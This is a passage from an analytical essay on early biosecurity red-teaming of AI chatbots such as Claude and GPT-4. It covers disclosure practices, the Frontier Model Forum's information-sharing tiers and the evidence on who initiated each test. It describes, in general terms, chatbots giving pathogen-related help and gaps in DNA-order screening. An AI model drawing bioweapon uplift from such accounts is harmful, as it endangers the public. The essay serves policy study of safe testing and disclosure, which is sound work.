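That argument covers the viruses, which scientists had already discussed widely, but not the rest of the paper. Soice and colleagues also described routes to acquiring a virus, gaps in the screening of DNA orders, and ways to get outside help. That information could also apply to other pathogens, including any that scientists identify later. If the paper's forecast about such agents was right, the information about acquisition would become more dangerous over time.

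Even for the viruses, a low probability may not be reassuring. Elsewhere in the paper, Soice and colleagues estimated that releasing one of the four would kill a million people on average if it had a 5% chance of causing a pandemic and a tenth of its historical death rate. To show that publishing the paper was a tolerable risk, they would have needed to argue that it barely raised the chance of such a release.

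The participants had obtained the information in an hour from public chatbots, and the protocols were already in scientific journals. The paper notes that the importance of screening DNA orders had been well known since 2006, yet many companies still didn't do it. Experts' warnings had evidently not been enough, and there were too many suppliers, contract laboratories and lawmakers to brief one by one.

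This is a good reason to publicize the weakness, but doing so doesn't require much detail. A lawmaker can understand that some DNA orders go unchecked without reading how a buyer might exploit that.

Soice and colleagues took some risk by publishing the details, but this didn't make the results much easier to check because the exercise had left no full record. A paper that described the viruses and routes only by category, but reported every attempt and refusal, would have been safer and more convincing.

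### What secrecy cost

Outsiders could not repeat the tests of GPT-4 or Claude because the questions were private and the public had no access to the versions without full safeguards. Readers had to trust the companies that sold the models and a contractor paid to test them.

Secrecy made the evidence less useful even to people inside the industry. In its January 2024 study, OpenAI cited the MIT class exercise and the Llama 2 study as research showing that models could share information about biological threats. For Claude, it wrote only that "statements from Anthropic indicate" similar findings. OpenAI was working with Gryphon, the firm that had tested Claude, but could not give readers any more evidence to examine. Skeptics such as the blogger 1a3orn had even less reason to be persuaded.

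The testers could have published more without helping an attacker. An attacker would learn nothing from how many biologists tested GPT-4, how many questions they put to search engines, or how much time they saved on average, nor from how many people graded Claude's answers and how often they agreed. The danger of spreading information explains why the testers left out the questions, but not why they left out these figures. OpenAI may have had no good figures on time saved, because the comparison with search engines was probably informal. Anthropic presumably had scores, since it said it had developed quantitative evaluations.

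Anthropic later acknowledged that the lack of common red-teaming practices made it harder to compare models objectively, according to Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024). The article also describes a continuing debate about disclosure, in which some people worried that publicizing a model's weaknesses would mainly help attackers.

That worry is strongest when a test finds something serious. Under the Forum's guidelines, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private if a model has crossed a danger threshold, and publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability.

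Together, the two rules would skew the public record, though each is sensible on its own. Suppose five of ten tests are reassuring and published in full, while the other five are alarming and published only as one-line summaries. A reviewer who counts only results that outsiders can check would conclude that all the evidence is reassuring. Something like this may already have happened on a small scale in the 2024 review of biological risk, which could make little use of Anthropic's brief report on Claude 3.

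### What became of Anthropic's disclosure process

In July 2023 Anthropic said it was testing a process for laboratories to tell one another about dangerous abilities and ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* compares this to cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately so the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it.

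The comparison works well for a jailbreak, which a developer can try to block, but less well for knowledge about biology. A developer can stop its own chatbot from sharing a fact but can't make the fact harmless. Developers also can't reliably fix an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The project appears to have moved to the Frontier Model Forum. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that the Forum was developing a disclosure process. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), some members had already discovered "capabilities, trends, and mitigations" related to national security, and this work could serve as a case study. That work presumably included Anthropic's biology project.

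The Frontier Model Forum announced a formal information-sharing agreement on March 28, 2025, 20 months after Anthropic described its pilot. All of the Forum's member companies signed the voluntary agreement, which covers ways of getting past safeguards, threats to the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including biological ones. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. Rival companies can break competition law by exchanging information, which probably explains some of the delay.

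About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop resources for handling biology requests that could have harmless or harmful uses. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member AI companies, and to distribute some tools that were too sensitive to publish.

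Anthropic's idea therefore survived, but it has done little for public trust. The update gives no count of the reports exchanged and no example of a biological finding that led a company to change a model. Governments are not guaranteed to see the findings either. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes briefings to officials about red-teaming results as voluntary and possibly informal, with both sides agreeing on what would be useful to share.

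In 2023 Anthropic also wanted impartial outside bodies to run national security tests. The British and American institutes later took on some of this work, but they still rely on developers for early access to models.

### How practice had changed by 2026

The Forum's 2025 guidelines divide information into three tiers.

| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, human scores, main findings and limitations |
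| Trusted experts, other developers and government agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results |
| Only those who need it to act | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private sets of questions |

A developer reporting a question-and-answer test should publish one example, with dangerous details such as the name of a virus removed. Details of specific weaknesses can be shared more widely after the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months.

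The 2023 reports by OpenAI on GPT-4 and Anthropic on Claude fell short of these standards because neither gave scores or described the biology experts' backgrounds in any detail. OpenAI's 2024 study meets most of the standards. The industry wrote the standards itself, though, and the Forum called them preliminary. The Forum's experts disagreed about whether to publish the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full abilities. Without knowing those techniques, an outsider can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out.

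Some researchers avoided much of the problem by making the tests less dangerous. SecureBio left explicitly hazardous material out of its virology questions, and the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial worked with a harmless substitute for a virus. Researchers can publish more about such tests, but readers have to assume that skill at the harmless task carries over to the dangerous one.

Anthropic also became more specific. In 2023 it gave only general statements, but by 2026 its results included feasibility scores and estimates of working time saved.

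Redaction may become less effective as models improve, a problem the experts at Gryphon's workshops foresaw. If a model can fill in a missing name or step from the surrounding text, testers will have to remove more of that text.

The New York Times faced the same choices in April 2026, when it reported on more than a dozen of scientists' conversations with chatbots. The scientists worried that articles about the risk could guide an attacker, but hoped that public attention would push companies to make their products safer. Kevin Esvelt withheld some conversations that he thought were too dangerous to share.

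The newspaper described the conversations in general terms and showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One expert found some of the suggested ways to spread infection "remarkably creative and realistic." When asked to respond, the companies said the chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Readers got more than they had from the 2023 reports because they could compare the opinions of several people outside the companies. But the scientists had chosen which conversations to share, so the article couldn't show how often chatbots gave such answers.

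Even a complete transcript may not show what a user intended, and readers who have only a summary are less able to judge. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic couldn't determine whether the scientists it reported blocking in September 2026 were doing legitimate research, because work that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen.

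David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who had criticized Gryphon's treatment of published information, had tested a chatbot for an AI company. He asked the Times not to name the pathogen the chatbot had discussed with him, because he feared inspiring an attack. He didn't name the chatbot either, because he had a confidentiality agreement with its maker. That agreement may have had some safety benefit, since naming a poorly protected model could attract attackers, but it also spared the company public criticism. Relman thought the safeguards the company added after his test were insufficient, and readers can't find out whether it has since improved them.

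## What evidence would show who started each test, and what is missing?

The best evidence of who started each test would be the messages people sent before it began, but very few of those are public. Most of the available evidence is statements that testers and companies made afterward, when they could benefit from how they described events. In most cases these statements are enough to show who contacted whom, but they rarely show whose idea a test was. Government records could supply some of the missing evidence, and a few are already public.

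### How far to trust each source

A source can be reliable on one point but not on another. Rocco Casagrande would know whether Anthropic contacted his firm first, but he may never have learned who suggested the firm to Anthropic. The ratings below cover only evidence about who started each test, not what the tests found.

| Source | What it supports | Interest that could color it | Value on who started it |
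|---|---|---|---|
| Author note in the MIT paper, June 2023 | Kevin Esvelt conceived the class exercise | His two nonprofits worked on remedies the paper proposed | Strong |
| Casagrande's written statement, December 2023 | Anthropic approached Gryphon | Gryphon sold testing to AI developers | Strong on who made contact, weak on whose idea it was |
| OpenAI's system card, March 2023 | OpenAI recruited the GPT-4 testers | OpenAI wanted to look careful as it launched a product | Strong on who recruited, weak on who proposed biology |
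| Anthropic's post and Dario Amodei's sworn testimony, July 2023 | Anthropic chose biology as a test project | Anthropic used the results in its case for government action | Fair |
| Esvelt's interview, April 2026 | He prepared the White House demonstration | He campaigns for tighter controls on biological information | Fair |
| Unnamed officials, August 2024 | Casagrande's team questioned the chatbot | Officials may want credit for noticing the danger early | Weak |

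The MIT note is the strongest evidence of who started a test because it names one person, and being named could bring blame as well as credit. OpenAI's technical report has a similar list of contributions, but it credits the people who ran the red-teaming and doesn't name whoever first thought of including biology.

Casagrande had a clear commercial interest in saying that Anthropic approached him. In the same statement, he wrote that he was glad the leading companies "have engaged us to lend our expertise," and he called for larger experiments of the kind his firm could run. An approach from a well-known developer was good advertising, and it made him look less like a salesman who had talked a client into worrying. Anthropic also had reason to prefer this account, since a company that looks for dangers in its own product seems more responsible than one that an outsider had to persuade. Their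 agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if one of them had preferred a different account. Casagrande's claim is still probably true, because it concerns a simple fact, he made it to senators within ten months of the event, and Anthropic could easily have contradicted it.

Amodei testified under oath, which gave him a strong reason not to invent a six-month study but had much less effect on what he emphasized or left out. If a funder or adviser had suggested the study, he could have omitted that without saying anything false.

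The officials who described the White House briefing to Bloomberg can reliably report only what Casagrande told them, and readers can't judge the officials' motives without knowing their names.

### What people have said since

Retellings of the black box story, such as Hiebert's in 2025, add no new witness and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Esvelt is a new witness. His interview conflicts with the earlier account of who prepared the box, and it also shows that a biosecurity scientist was questioning a public chatbot about pathogens at about the time Gryphon was testing Claude. The New York Times did not say whether anyone had asked him to. He has kept testing chatbots since then, and his stated reason would apply whether or not a company invited him: "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix."

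This makes it more likely that someone outside the companies would have raised the alarm anyway, though it doesn't affect the evidence that Anthropic approached Gryphon. But Esvelt was recalling events from three years earlier and had by then consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a dated message confirming his memory would help.

In September 2025, Anthropic explained why it takes biological risk seriously, starting from the point that AI is "a dual-use technology." This explanation gives a motive for testing and fits the one the company gave in 2023, but it does not record how Anthropic came to hire Gryphon.

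Former officials have said little that helps show who started the tests. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, said biological misuse was something "we were very alert to in the Biden administration," according to AlterNet. His example was the executive order of October 2023, which came after the first tests. He now advises Anthropic, so he has an interest in how people remember this period.

People from the White House team may be better witnesses, since they might know who invited Casagrande and whether any agency had already thought of testing a chatbot. Three former officials who had worked on biological security spoke anonymously to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about the team. The New York Times reported that several senior biosecurity experts left the executive branch in 2025. They may be freer to talk now than they were in office.

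### The missing records

| Record | What it would settle | Who probably has it | How an outsider could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emails and contract between Anthropic and Gryphon | Who wrote first, whether anyone introduced them, and who defined the test | Anthropic, and perhaps Deloitte | Voluntary release, a lawsuit or a congressional demand |
| OpenAI's recruitment letters | When OpenAI decided to include biology, and what it asked experts to look for | OpenAI and the testers | From OpenAI or a willing tester |
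| Names of the biology testers | What kind of experts they were and how OpenAI found them | OpenAI and the testers | The same |
| Date and plan of the MIT class session | Whether Esvelt planned it before he heard about Gryphon's results | Esvelt, his co-teacher and the participants | By asking them |
| Agency emails and briefing papers | Whether an official asked for a test before the companies ran theirs | Federal agencies and the National Archives | Records requests, some of them only from 2030 |

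The emails between Anthropic and Gryphon would be the most useful evidence. A message from Anthropic that already described the questions it wanted would show that the company had conceived the test. A message that began "we were told to talk to you" would suggest that someone else had. A pitch from Gryphon dated January 2023 would contradict Casagrande's account. The contract alone would be less useful, because it would show what the two sides agreed on but not who had proposed it. Deloitte may have had Gryphon's copies since it bought the firm in 2024, although a buyer doesn't necessarily take over every old file.

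OpenAI's invitation letters should be easier to find because more than 50 people tested GPT-4. The testers' nondisclosure agreements reportedly covered some details of their findings, but may not cover the invitations. None of the published accounts identifies a biology tester, so a letter from even one would be valuable evidence of who started the biology tests. Some agreements are stricter, though, like the one that kept David Relman from naming the chatbot he had tested.

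The date of the MIT test is the easiest missing fact to establish. About ten people attended, and a calendar entry or an email to the class would be enough. MIT is a private university, so the public has no legal right to demand its files.

### What the open records show

White House visitor logs may show who attended the April 2023 briefing. The White House (2023) released 69,858 records for that month on July 30, and anyone can download them from its *Visitor Logs* page. They cover the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, where the briefing took place. An entry for Casagrande would confirm the date and might identify his host. An entry for one of Esvelt's colleagues on the same day would help explain how the box got there.

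The absence of both names from the White House logs would prove little. The White House said it would leave out records whose release could threaten national security, and a small number from especially sensitive meetings. A briefing on how to start a pandemic could have qualified. Fox News also cites a Bloomberg review that found gaps in the logs from the first two years of Biden's presidency, shortly before the briefing.

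If the Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the meeting and invited Casagrande, a researcher could also request its visitor logs now. The office is one of four agencies in the White House complex whose logs a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 are covered by the Freedom of Information Act, according to Public Citizen's *Visitor logs from four key White House complex agencies are made public*. The Act lets the public request federal records.

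Emails among the president's own staff will take longer to obtain, because the public can't request Biden's presidential records until January 20, 2030, according to the Biden Presidential Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*. There is a precedent for such a request. The Obama Presidential Library has released electronic records in response to a request about named visitors, including the oil executive Rex Tillerson.

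That right rests on the Presidential Records Act, which the Justice Department declared unconstitutional on April 1, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*). In May, a federal judge ruled that the White House must keep following the law (Bloomberg Government, *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*, 2026). Biden's records are probably safe because the National Archives already has them, but a higher court could still change the rules for access.

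Federal contract databases have many records on Gryphon, but none found so far explains the Claude tests. HigherGov (2023), a commercial database, lists a $12.9 million Pentagon award on June 2, 2023, for support services on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and a Federal Emergency Management Agency order that August worth up to $2.4 million. Neither description mentions AI, although contracts this broad could include a small AI task. Both awards came months after Gryphon had begun working with AI developers. The Anthropic contract involved no federal money, as far as anyone has said, so it won't appear in these databases.

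British records are more revealing. Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British taskforce's first progress report, said on September 7 that a neutral third party should develop tests, because otherwise companies risked "marking their own homework." IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported that the taskforce had hired Gryphon by October 20, so the other G7 government on Gryphon's client list that month was almost certainly Britain's.

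A later contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024), gives a price of £267,618.41 and a date of January 23, 2024. The department held no competition because, it said, only Gryphon could supply the services. Gryphon was also working for several of the companies whose work the government wanted checked independently. The notice shows that a government was paying Gryphon within a year of Anthropic's approach, but it can't show that any government had been willing to pay before that approach.

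### If Anthropic had not called

We can know who started a test without knowing how much difference that person made. If other people were about to start the same test, it would have happened soon anyway. A company that agreed to provide a model may also matter more than the person who asked for it, if nobody else could have provided one.

Suppose Anthropic had not called Gryphon in early 2023. The table shows who else might have run a similar test by February 2024.

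| Candidate | Motive | Money | Skill | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Already testing GPT-4 for biorisk | Ample | Outside experts | Its own, with or without full safeguards |
| Esvelt's group | Long worried about engineered pandemics | Research grants | Biologists | Public chatbots and open-weight models |
| RAND | Its president wanted research on AI and biology | Donations and operating income | Some staff, plus 18 researchers from Gryphon | Through companies, with safeguards |
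| British taskforce | Wanted tests independent of companies | £100 million | Hired from outside, including Gryphon | Promised by three developers in June 2023 |
| US biodefense agencies | No clear duty before October 2023 | Ample | Many scientists | Public chatbots |
| Gryphon | A new line of business | Unclear | Virologists and microbiologists | Public chatbots |

OpenAI is the strongest candidate because it had all four ingredients and had begun before Anthropic's approach, so it can't have been following Anthropic's example. Britain had most of the four ingredients by the autumn. The others could have questioned public chatbots, but would have needed a developer's help to test a leading model without its full safeguards.

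Some of the tests later in 2023 may have happened because of Anthropic's call, so they don't prove that someone else would have started testing without it. RAND used Gryphon's researchers, and Britain thought no other firm could do its work. Gryphon had gained some of its experience by testing Claude. OpenAI also used Gryphon for its 2024 study, though OpenAI's earlier work on GPT-4 shows that it could find biology experts elsewhere.

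Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI and Esvelt each had a 60% chance of running a similar test within the year, and RAND and Britain each had a 30% chance. If the chances were independent, at least one test would have happened about 92% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.92). Leaving out RAND and Britain lowers this only to 84%. The chances weren't fully independent, since the same developers could have refused access to several of the four, so both figures would be somewhat lower.

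Biologists would therefore very likely have questioned some leading chatbot about weapons by February 2024. A test as systematic as Gryphon's, on a model without full safeguards, is less certain but still more likely than not. It is much less likely that anyone would have had comparable results ready by July 2023, when Amodei testified. Anthropic's call probably mattered most because it brought the tests forward and made Gryphon the firm that everyone else then hired. The earlier start could be important because the models were improving so fast.

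This answer would be stronger if OpenAI's files from 2022 contained plans for a larger biology study, or if Esvelt's notes showed that he planned the class exercise before he knew of Gryphon's results. It would be weaker if emails showed that OpenAI, RAND and Esvelt each expanded their work after hearing what Gryphon had found in Claude. An early message in which a single funder or adviser urged several of these groups to test for biological misuse would change the answer most, because the groups would then not have acted independently.
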